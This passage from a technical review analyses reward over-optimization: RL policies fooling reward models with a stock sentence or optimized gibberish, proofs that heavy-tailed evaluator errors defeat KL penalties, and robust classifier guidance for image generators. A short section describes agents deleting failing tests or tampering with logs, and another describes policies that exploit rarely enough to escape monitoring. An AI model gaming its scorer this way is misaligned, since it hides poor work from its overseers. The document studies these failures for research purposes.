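| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.38 | not run | not run |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

Reinforcement learning reached a perfect score against Qwen within the first 100 training steps, although Qwen had looked like the robust evaluator after the token search alone. The policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A single bad step holds down the whole score, and this sentence contains no mistake. The token search probably missed this answer because it had to leave the flawed solution in place, while reinforcement learning could drop it.

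Local hardening would not have helped here, because the evaluator scored the sentence correctly by the standard it was built on. Training it to give similar scores to similar sentences would only preserve the exploit. The evidence that Qwen resisted the token search is also weak, since the search used eight solutions and the researchers tested the result on eight others.

With the smaller Skywork model as the evaluator, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To see what the evaluator was rewarding, the researchers reworded those solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.25 to 0.64 in training, and rewording cut it to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest didn't come from correct answers either, since accuracy stayed near zero throughout.

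The near-zero accuracy needs careful interpretation because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, and even a perfect evaluator would have had few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that both evaluators give high scores to worthless work, but not how they would perform on problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

### High scores for nonsense

In those runs the policy still wrote readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* removes that restriction. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning on an evaluator's scores alone, without a KL penalty, and passes the output through a fixed scrambling step, so the evaluator no longer scores ordinary language. The researchers tested two kinds of scrambling on two evaluators, one built on a Llama model and one on a Qwen model. The Llama-based evaluator had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public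 test of reward models. For comparison, they also scored GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text | Llama-based evaluator, average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based evaluator, average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimized nonsense, one scrambling | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
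| Optimized nonsense, the other scrambling | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The optimized texts mix fragments of several languages with repeated scraps of computer code. The largest average lead in the table is 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense to GPT-5's answer.

Random tokens scored badly, so the evaluators don't simply give high scores to anything strange. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that networks often return unremarkable outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but the optimizer found the exceptions. Before training, the scrambled text that later reached +43.78 averaged −18.15, and about 1% of it beat GPT-5's answers.

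A guarantee that the score changes slowly would not rule out this result. The scores of the best nonsense and the random tokens are 47 points apart, but each text can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so an average change of 0.023 points per token is enough to cover the gap. An evaluator hardened so that no single token could move its score by more than 0.03 points could still behave this way.

The experiment needs no gold model, because any reader can see that the text is worthless. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because an ordinary chatbot would almost never write such text. Like the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling, the text would require an enormous KL divergence from a normal policy. So the experiment shows that these inputs exist and that reinforcement learning can find them from scores alone. Whether they would still be worth producing under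 a KL penalty depends on how heavy the tail of the evaluator's error is. The researchers suggest training evaluators on the nonsense, which would close the gaps they found, but others might remain.

### Tuning an image generator through the evaluator

Developers of image generators can apply pressure more directly because the evaluator and the generator are both differentiable, so the gradient of the score passes back through the image into the generator's weights. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that under earlier methods of maximizing image rewards, scores rose while people judged the pictures worse, and that developers responded by stopping training before it collapsed. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), the typical signs of this problem are recurring styles and colours when the evaluator models human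 preferences, and simpler or missing backgrounds when it checks for something specific, such as whether the requested objects are present.

In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the usual restraint, a training term that keeps the generator close to an existing model. They rebuilt Diff-Instruct++, which adds this term to an evaluator's score, and found that the score's gradients were far larger than the restraint's. When they replaced the original evaluator with a newer one, HPS v2.1, Diff-Instruct++ and a similar method both collapsed into unusable images.

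Their own method drops that term. Instead, it penalizes changes to the generator's weights and optimizes the scores from several evaluators at once. Luo and colleagues assume that a good image scores well with every evaluator, while the artifacts that fool one rarely fool the others. The images improved as they added evaluators, and with only one the colours were oversaturated.

Even a held-out evaluator, one not used in training, can miss the effects of over-optimization. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports tuning the image generator SD3.5-M and scoring its images every 30 training steps with ImageReward, a held-out model of human preferences. On one set of prompts, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps, while a measure of how much the images for one prompt differ from each other fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward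 rates one image at a time, so its score can't reflect this loss of variety, and adding more evaluators that work the same way wouldn't help. The paper still reports held-out scores but doesn't use them to measure over-optimization.

Human judgment is a better check, and on one point it favours hardening. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares people's preferences with an evaluator's sharpness, which is how abruptly its score changes around an image. People tended to prefer images where the evaluator was less sharp, with a correlation between sharpness and preference of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. The paper therefore tunes the generator against a flattened version of the score, which penalizes sharp peaks. The correlation doesn't prove that sharpness caused the bad images, but it suggests that local smoothness removes some of the faults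 an optimizer would otherwise exploit.

### Changing the scorer

In all these experiments the optimizer could change only the output it submitted. An agent that can edit files and run programs may also be able to change how its output is scored. Wang and colleagues list cases such as rewriting tests, tampering with logs and exploiting a camera's angle. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

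Robustness guarantees compare two inputs to the same evaluator, so they don't apply when an agent changes the evaluator itself. Suppose a program passes seven of its ten tests, and a coding agent deletes the three that fail. The score rises from 70% to 100%, although the program, which is the evaluator's input, hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models could.

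## How heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty protects the true reward only if a policy that stays close to the base policy can't raise its score by much. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only worked like early stopping, which still helps if a small divergence produces only a small rise in score. Kwa and colleagues proved that this condition fails when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then stay arbitrarily close to the base policy and reach an arbitrarily high average score while being no more useful than the base policy.

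### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a score distribution, T(t), is the probability that a score exceeds t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, which means that e^(at) · T(t) grows without limit for every a > 0. It is light-tailed if its tail shrinks faster than every exponential. The exponential distribution, with tail e^(−t), falls between the two. Kwa and colleagues define only heavy tails and call all others light, including exponential ones, which causes a problem for one of their theorems.

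*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ). Normal distributions correspond to θ = 2, exponentials to θ = 1, and heavy tails to any θ below 1. Power-law tails such as t^(−3) are eventually heavier than all of these.

Tails matter for KL because making an event of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats. Making every answer score above t therefore requires at least log(1/T(t)) nats, where T(t) is the original probability that an answer scores above t. Dividing by t gives the approximate KL divergence needed per point of score.

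| Tail T(t) | Type | Nats to lift every answer above t | Nats per point, t = 100 | Nats per point, t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²) | light | t² | 100 | 10,000 |
| exp(−t) | boundary | t | 1 | 1 |
| exp(−√t) | heavy | √t | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| t^(−3) | heavy | 3 log t | 0.14 | 0.003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty per point of score gained falls towards zero as the policy targets higher scores, whereas with light-tailed errors it rises. A policy optimized against heavy-tailed errors therefore gains the most score for a given penalty by targeting the most extreme scores.

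### The proof

Suppose the base policy's scores average 0 and have a heavy tail T. For any amount c by which we want to raise the average, and any threshold t larger than c, we can build a new policy as follows. We multiply the probabilities of all answers that score above t by the same factor, chosen so that they add up to c/t, and scale down the probabilities of all other answers by a common factor so that the total stays 1.

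The average score rises by at least about c. Answers scoring above t have a total probability of c/t, so they contribute more than c to the average. The remaining answers average slightly below 0 because they exclude the highest scores, but this shortfall shrinks to 0 as t grows.

Answers above t have become (c/t)/T(t) times likelier, and the KL divergence averages the logarithms of such factors. For large t, c/t is bigger than T(t), so the other answers have become less likely, and their logarithms are negative and only reduce the total. Therefore

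KL ≤ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / T(t) ) ≤ (c/t) · log( 1/T(t) ),

where the last step holds because c/t is less than 1.

Only the last step uses the heavy tail. For any a > 0, the definition of a heavy tail means that T(t) is larger than e^(−a·t) once t is large enough, so log(1/T(t)) is less than a·t. The KL divergence is then less than (c/t) · a·t = ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more. Because c was arbitrary, a policy can reach any average score within any positive limit on KL divergence.

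For example, suppose that c = 10 and that a score exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t ≥ 1. The scores then have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

| | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above t, base policy | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10^18 |
| Answers above t, new policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average score, new policy | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| KL from base policy (nats) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
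| Largest possible gain if scores were normal | 0.55σ | 0.024σ |

With t = 1,000, the answers above the threshold average 1,500 points. A policy that gives them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15 points, since the other 99% of its answers still contribute nearly all of the original average of 1.5. That gain is about 17 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the scores were normal with standard deviation σ, no policy could gain more than σ√(2·KL), which is about half a standard deviation at the same KL.

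A fixed KL limit doesn't help either, because the policy then scores highest by cheating less often and more extremely. At the same 0.15 nats, it can give answers that score above a million 0.43% of the time, which raises its average score to about 6,500.

Tails much lighter than a power law also cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which someone picks one of n random numbers, usually at random and occasionally by taking the largest. A policy can do the same by usually copying the base policy but using best-of-n for one in every log n answers. Its KL divergence stays below 1 nat however large n is. If scores under the base policy have the tail exp(−√t), and so an average of 2, this policy's average score is about 10 for n = 1,000, 17 for a million and 31 for a trillion.

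### From scores to chatbots

The proof concerns distributions of scores, but a language model writes tokens. Kwa and colleagues apply the proof to chatbots using two facts: each token is added to the end of the text, and the evaluator scores only the finished answer. The construction multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same score by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of answers equals the divergence between their distributions of scores. A model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the new distribution of answers exactly. It gives each possible next token a probability equal to that token's share of the total probability, under the new distribution, of all answers that begin with the text so far.

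If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the base policy can barely change the average true reward. The score therefore rises without limit while the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The result doesn't assume that the errors are independent of the true reward, because the extreme answers are too rare to move the average true reward, whatever they are worth.

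If the worst answers can do only limited harm, the outcome is only as bad as not optimizing at all. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 blog post on the same problem, objected to the word "catastrophic" for this reason. But *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post that presents the proof informally, warns that a heavy-tailed true reward could fall without limit. An agent that behaves normally 99,999 times and then does something ruinous would fit the construction.

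Such a policy would also be hard to spot from its outputs. Someone who read 1,000 answers from the t = 1,000,000 policy would have a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one. A commenter on the 2024 post argued that training normally has to sample an extreme answer before it can reinforce it, and that anyone monitoring the scores would notice such a huge outlier. The reply to this comment accepts the point for current methods. The remaining worry is that with future methods, an agent might work out what earns a high score without ever trying it in training, or might learn in ways that people can't inspect.

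### Why light tails hold

The reweighting formula for the optimal policy also gives the limit for light tails. Since the penalized objective can never exceed β · log Z, every policy satisfies

E[score] ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β · log Z,

where Z is the base policy's average of exp(score/β). This holds for every β, so the β that gives the smallest right-hand side gives the tightest limit. For normal scores with mean 0, β · log Z equals σ²/(2β), and the best choice of β gives σ√(2·KL). For a heavy tail, Z is infinite at every β, so the inequality gives no limit. The penalized problem then has no solution either, because some other policy always does better.

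*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain under the optimal policy is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the base and optimized policies. For normal scores this equals σ²/β, the same as the square-root formula, but for other distributions the square root may be only an upper limit.

The limit loosens gradually between the normal and heavy-tailed cases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that for somewhat heavier tails, up to exponential ones, the limit gains a term that grows in proportion to KL. It suggests looking for base policies whose rewards have heavier tails, which leave training more room for improvement. This is good advice if the tail comes from the true reward, since some answers are then exceptionally good, but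 if it comes from the error, the extra room goes to exploits. The KL divergence is the same in both cases.

Theorists have not closed this gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that KL-regularized learning performs well even when the reward is somewhat wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

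### Selecting answers above a threshold

Heavy-tailed errors can also cause trouble without a KL penalty, including when an optimizer simply draws answers from the base policy and keeps those that score above some threshold. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyzes this case for independent error and true reward.

Normal tails fall off faster the further out they go. Fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above average are also above 5. If the error and the true reward both have normal tails, a very high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of each, so raising the score threshold raises the true reward too. Heavy tails fall off more and more slowly, so once an error is large, an even larger one is not much less likely. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary true reward. The exponential distribution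 is the boundary between the two cases, because each extra point reduces its tail probability by the same factor.

Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has the tail t^(−3). The answers that score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.03, and those above 1,000 average about 0.003. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average keeps falling toward the base policy's average as the threshold rises. They assume that the true reward has a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, and that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Conversely, if the error's tail becomes arbitrarily steep, as a normal tail does, the average true reward of the selected answers grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

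El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing too hard doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

These results describe limits, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n to see how soon the true reward starts to fall. They gave the error half the standard deviation of the true reward, so in most of their simulations the score correlated at 0.89 with the true reward, which would be good by ordinary standards. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising up to 65,536 candidates. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal and Student's t), it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, or roughly 4 to 6 nats. With errors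 from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, optimization never noticeably raised the true reward.

### When light-tailed errors do harm

Kwa and colleagues claim that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, an unbounded true reward can grow without limit. This holds when the tails of both the error and the true reward are lighter than every exponential. Because the two are independent, the factor exp(error/β) averages out, and at any given β the true reward has the same distribution as it would if the evaluator made no errors. The errors only use up part of the KL budget. With normal errors as widely spread as the true reward, a budget of 8 nats raises the true reward by 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 4 if there were no errors.

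The claim fails for exponential tails, which count as light under the paper's definition. Suppose the true reward and the error are exponentially distributed with means of 1 and 2. After reweighting, both are still exponential, with means of 1/(1 − 1/β) for the true reward and 1/(1/2 − 1/β) for the error.

| β | Average true reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4 |
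| 2.5 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 2.1 | 1.91 | 42 |
| 2.01 | 1.99 | 402 |

As β falls toward 2, the error grows without limit, but the true reward never exceeds 2. When β is 2 or less, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. Selecting answers above a rising threshold also caps the true reward at 2. If the two averages are swapped, so that the true reward has the slower-fading tail, the true reward grows without limit and the error levels off at 2. For exponential tails, then, the outcome depends on which tail fades more slowly. The theorem about thresholds avoids this problem because its condition on the error rules out exponential tails.

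Light-tailed errors can also cause trouble when they depend on the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator is correct whenever the true reward lies outside the range −1 to 1. Inside that range, its errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and a larger standard deviation than the true reward's. This evaluator is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy range, so the true reward of the selected answers can't pass 1. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because answers at the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to reach a given score. If the noisy range runs from −2 to −1 instead, the limit is −1, and optimization makes the answers worse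 than the base policy's.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more systematically. When the true reward and the error are jointly normal with mean 0, the selected answers' average true reward grows in proportion to the score threshold, with slope

(variance of true reward + covariance) / (variance of true reward + variance of error + 2 · covariance),

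where the covariance is between the true reward and the error. They prove this for a true reward that varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. They call this case benign, because optimization keeps working even though the correlation between score and true reward among the selected answers falls to zero. A developer who checked only that correlation would wrongly conclude that the evaluator had stopped being useful.

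The same formula gives a much worse result if the error varies more than the true reward and the evaluator overrates bad answers. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.25. Every 4 extra points of score then lowers the true reward by 1 point, and the true reward can fall without limit. Both distributions are normal, so light tails alone don't protect the true reward.

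Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly on poor answers. The true reward is never negative and averages 1 under the base policy. If the error's tail is t^(−3), answers that score above 100 have an average true reward of about one millionth, so optimization removes nearly all of the base policy's true reward. In this construction, the true reward falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter. With the heavier tail t^(−2), the same average is about one ten-thousandth.

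Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the evaluators' errors depended on the gold reward, though they allow that those errors may have been heavy-tailed.

### The tails of real evaluators

Kwa and colleagues measured two evaluators, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant reward model built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 answers of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2-chat had written.

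"Catastrophic Goodhart" compares reward model scores with normal and exponential distributions. It also uses the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power law from the largest values in a sample and should settle on a steady number if the tail is a power law. Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores for the Llama answers, and the Hill estimator never settled on those. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They were more spread out at the extremes than a normal distribution, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. The Llama answers matter most, because the theorem concerns the distribution of scores under the base policy, and no developer would start from random tokens.

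A light-tailed score doesn't prove a light-tailed error, since two heavy tails could cancel, but Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely. The sample size is a bigger limitation, because 16,000 samples provide no direct evidence about events much rarer than 1 in 16,000, and the t = 1,000 policy exploited answers that occur once in a billion.

They therefore ran the token search to look for rare high scores. Its best string, which Llama 2-chat would almost never write, gave a gain of only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper prints the gain as 0.02571, but its stated method, taking 1% of the difference between the string's score of 2.2377 and 0.3329, gives 0.019. The printed figure matches what you get by adding the two numbers instead of subtracting. The gain is small either way, and the same 13.35 nats would be enough to keep only the best one in 630,000 of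 the base policy's ordinary answers.

The string would be worth producing only if β were below about 0.002. At β = 0.1, a string this improbable would need to score 134 points more than an ordinary answer. The nonsense that later fooled other evaluators outscored GPT-5's answers by at most 26 points, though those evaluators' scales differ from Starling's. The KL penalty therefore handles this exploit easily. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that others score far higher.

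Reward-model training does nothing to prevent very large errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the gap between a learned reward and the true one can grow without limit even if the model fits its training data perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 10-point lead in reward already predicts that people will prefer the better answer 99.995% of the time, so a 20-point lead fits the same choices almost equally well. The training data therefore barely constrain the size of the lead when people agree on which answer is better.

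Other kinds of reward may be heavier-tailed than preference scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that financial returns and personal wealth are heavy-tailed, and that agents in simulated worlds have exploited faults in the physics to reach values thousands of times above normal. A model that rates answers on an unlimited scale might also be tricked into giving an enormous number. If an agent is trained to maximise its expected wealth, its optimal policy could be to behave normally almost all the time and occasionally try to hack its own bank account.

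### How likely the bad policies are

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues concede that training need not find them. In the power-law example with β = 1, a policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases gets 16.5 − 0.15, or about 16.3, after the penalty. A policy that always gives such answers gets about 1,500 − 21, or 1,479. The penalized objective therefore doesn't favor staying close to the base policy. Kwa and colleagues expect the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, in which case the true reward might also rise.

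A fixed KL budget changes this. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust how good its ordinary answers are, how often it cheats and how extreme its cheating is. Improving ordinary answers uses some of the budget and, if the true reward is light-tailed, can raise the score only by a limited amount, whereas more extreme cheating can raise it without limit. They think the policy would probably use almost none of the budget to improve its ordinary answers, leaving the true reward close to the base policy's. The same applies when developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

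To see the pattern in practice, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated one reward model's score as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted β, the weight on the KL penalty, to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Halfway through, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the model was filling its answers with the word, and the combined score had passed a billion. The experiment confirms that PPO can find a heavy-tailed error and that adjusting β doesn't stop it. It gives no evidence about how common such errors are, because they added this one themselves. They also note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the collapse.

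Ordinary training also seems to fall well short of the worst case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, with the highest score any policy could reach at the same divergence on summarizing and safety tasks. Both algorithms gained only a fraction of what was available, while best-of-n came close to the maximum. However, the researchers estimated that maximum from 10,000 answers per prompt, so it leaves out any exploit much rarer than 1 in 10,000, which is the kind the theorem relies on.

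The independence assumption is the other weak point, though only for the more optimistic results. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argued that errors in practice don't behave like independent noise. A good evaluator works well on the cases its designers had in mind, but its scores may be unrelated to quality elsewhere. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that uses superhumanly clever manipulation. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

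### Bounded and clipped rewards

The theorem doesn't apply to an evaluator whose scores have an upper limit. Strictly speaking, every chatbot evaluator has such a limit, because there are finitely many possible answers of limited length and one of them must have the highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a tail as effectively heavy if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to sufficiently large values.

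Clipping, which replaces every score above a cap with the cap itself, sets a lower limit on the KL divergence needed to raise the average score. In the power-law example, clipping at 100 means that one answer in a million from the base policy scores exactly 100. Raising the average by 10 points then requires a KL divergence of at least about 1 nat. Without clipping, the required divergence could be made arbitrarily close to zero, though 1 nat is still far less than a normal distribution would require.

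The developer has to clip each answer's score separately. Passing the average score through a function that levels off makes the problem worse. Once the average is high enough, raising it further barely improves the objective, so the optimizer does best by reducing the KL divergence towards zero. With heavy-tailed errors, it can do that while keeping the average high, and the true reward ends up near the base policy's.

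Clipping also discards information about extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss or pursue a very large gain. Clipping does less damage when the reward is only a proxy. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

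A bounded evaluator can still reward the wrong answers. The apologising chatbot's scores never exceeded 1, yet at β = 0.1 it apologised 99.6% of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when the evaluator and the true reward are both bounded, training on the evaluator loses at most C × σ × ε of true reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and ε is the typical size of the error, both measured on the base policy's answers. The constant C depends on β. For the chatbot, C must be at least 1.2 at β = 1 and at least 50 at β = 0.1, so when the penalty is weak, the loss can be large even if the average error is small.

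Hardening an evaluator can make the tail of its scores lighter if the robustness guarantee is global. If the score can never change by more than L per unit of distance, a score far above normal requires an answer far from normal, so extreme scores can't be more common than extreme distances. For text of limited length, this also caps the range of scores. If changing one token can move the score by at most 0.03, the scores of two answers of up to 2,048 tokens can't differ by more than about 61 points. A local guarantee doesn't limit the tail, because an evaluator could be perfectly stable around every familiar answer and still give a score of 1,000 to one answer in a billion.

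## Why guidance by robust classifiers works in image generation

Image generation seems to contradict the case against relying on hardening. Developers can improve generated images by steering the generator with a classifier's gradient, a method called guidance. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) did this with a classifier hardened only at radius 0.5, although the generator moved more than 200 units from random noise to a finished picture.

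### Steering a generator step by step

Their generator is a diffusion model. To train one, developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise) as the step number t rises. A neural network, the denoiser, learns to predict ε from the mixture. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh randomness.

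Guidance adds a classifier to this loop. Dhariwal and Nichol, who proposed this form of the method in 2021, trained the classifier on noisy images at every noise level so that it would work on half-finished pictures. If a user asks for a hen, each step goes as follows.

1. The denoiser turns the current noisy image into a mean μ and a spread σ for the next, slightly cleaner one.
2. The classifier computes log p(hen | image), the logarithm of the probability that the noisy image shows a hen, and the gradient g of that number with respect to every pixel.
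3. The sampler shifts the mean to μ + s·σ²·g and draws the next image from a normal distribution around it.

The number s is the guidance scale. Each shift is small. If σ is 0.05 and the gradient at some pixel is 4, then a scale of 1 moves the pixel's mean by 0.01, a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise in that step. The shifts add up over the 250 steps that Kawar and colleagues ran.

Bayes' rule explains why the method makes sense:

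log p(image | hen) = log p(image) + log p(hen | image) − log p(hen).

The last term is the same for every image, so the gradient of the left side is the sum of the gradients of the first two terms on the right. The denoiser's predicted noise gives the first gradient, up to a known factor, and the classifier gives the second. If both networks are accurate, guidance at s = 1 makes a generator of all kinds of images produce images of hens.

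Kawar and colleagues used their classifier for an easier task than this. Their generator already received the class label as an input and would have produced hens without guidance, so guidance only had to make the hens clearer.

### Why an ordinary classifier's gradient can mislead

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to label as many images correctly as possible. Guidance uses the gradient of the classifier's log probability with respect to the image, which that training hardly constrains.

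Kawar and colleagues support this point with a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020). If h_j is a classifier's raw score for class j, the probability of class y is

p(y | x) = exp(h_y) / Σ exp(h_j).

Adding the same function g(x) to every raw score leaves every probability unchanged, because the factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The loss and the accuracy therefore stay the same too. But the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

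The proof doesn't quite apply to guidance, which follows the gradient of log p(y | x). Because g cancels there too, it doesn't affect that gradient. The proof also doesn't show that adversarial training helps, as Kawar and colleagues suggest it does, because the attack used in adversarial training follows the gradient of the loss, where g also cancels.

A small change to the construction saves most of the argument. Adding a fine ripple, such as 0.001 · sin(10,000·u), to the raw score for hens alone, where u is position along some direction in image space, changes no log probability by more than 0.001. The training loss therefore hardly changes, but the score's slope along u can change by as much as 10. Two classifiers with nearly the same loss can therefore steer a generator in very different directions.

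Adversarial training wouldn't remove a ripple that fine either, but it does penalise a steep slope that keeps going. If the slope of 10 persists over the whole radius of 0.5, it lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 5, which takes a classifier from 90% confidence to 6%. The attack finds that slope during training and the next update flattens it, whereas ordinary training has no step that does this.

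### Why hardening makes gradients readable

Suppose that ear shape separates cats from dogs in 95% of photographs, and that each of 10,000 pixels is also, on average, 0.04 standard deviations brighter for cats and 0.04 darker for dogs. One such pixel is almost useless for telling them apart. But if the pixels vary independently, the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the same units, so its sign gives the right answer 99.997% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore learn to use the pixels, and following its gradient towards "cat" will brighten thousands of them by an amount nobody can see.

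Suppose adversarial training lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.08. If the attacker darkens every pixel of a cat photograph by 0.08, the average pixel value moves from +0.04 to −0.04, and a classifier that relies on that average is wrong nearly every time. The ears survive the attack, so an adversarially trained classifier has to use them instead, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs drops to 95%. Following its gradient towards "cat" now reshapes the ears, a change a person can see and recognise. According to Kawar and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) also found on synthetic data that ordinary training relied on many weakly informative features, while adversarial training was far more likely to rely on a few strong ones.

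Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, note that no numerical measure of it exists, partly because countless changes would make an image look more like a cat. They test for it by running an attack with a very large radius towards a chosen class and looking at the resulting image.

They also tested whether the reverse holds by training classifiers only on unaltered images, with an extra term that rewarded gradients for pointing in sensible directions. For some classifiers, this meant toward an example image, or the average image, of the target class. For others, the direction came from a diffusion model. The resulting classifiers resisted attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones. Adding the same term to existing adversarial training methods also raised robustness, by up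 to 2.24% against the attacks used in training and up to 5.25% against others.

Kaur and colleagues (2019) found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images also makes a classifier's gradients easier to interpret, though less so than adversarial training does. Every classifier used for guidance is trained on noisy images, so even the ordinary one in the experiment below had some of this advantage.

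### Robust guidance on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues couldn't reuse an existing robust classifier because guidance needs one that works at every noise level. For each training image, they added noise at a random level and ran a gradient attack of up to seven steps within a distance of 0.5. They stopped the attack as soon as the classifier misclassified the image, because full-strength attacks on very noisy images can overwhelm a classifier at the start of training.

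They used 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet images and Dhariwal and Nichol's generator and classifier architecture, so that only the classifier's training differed. They generated 50 images for each of 1,000 classes and scored them on three measures. FID compares generated and real images using the internal features of Inception V3, an image classifier, and a lower score is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

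| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Guidance with an ordinary classifier cut FID by 2.94, and using a robust one cut it by a further 0.12, so the ordinary classifier accounted for 96% of the total improvement.

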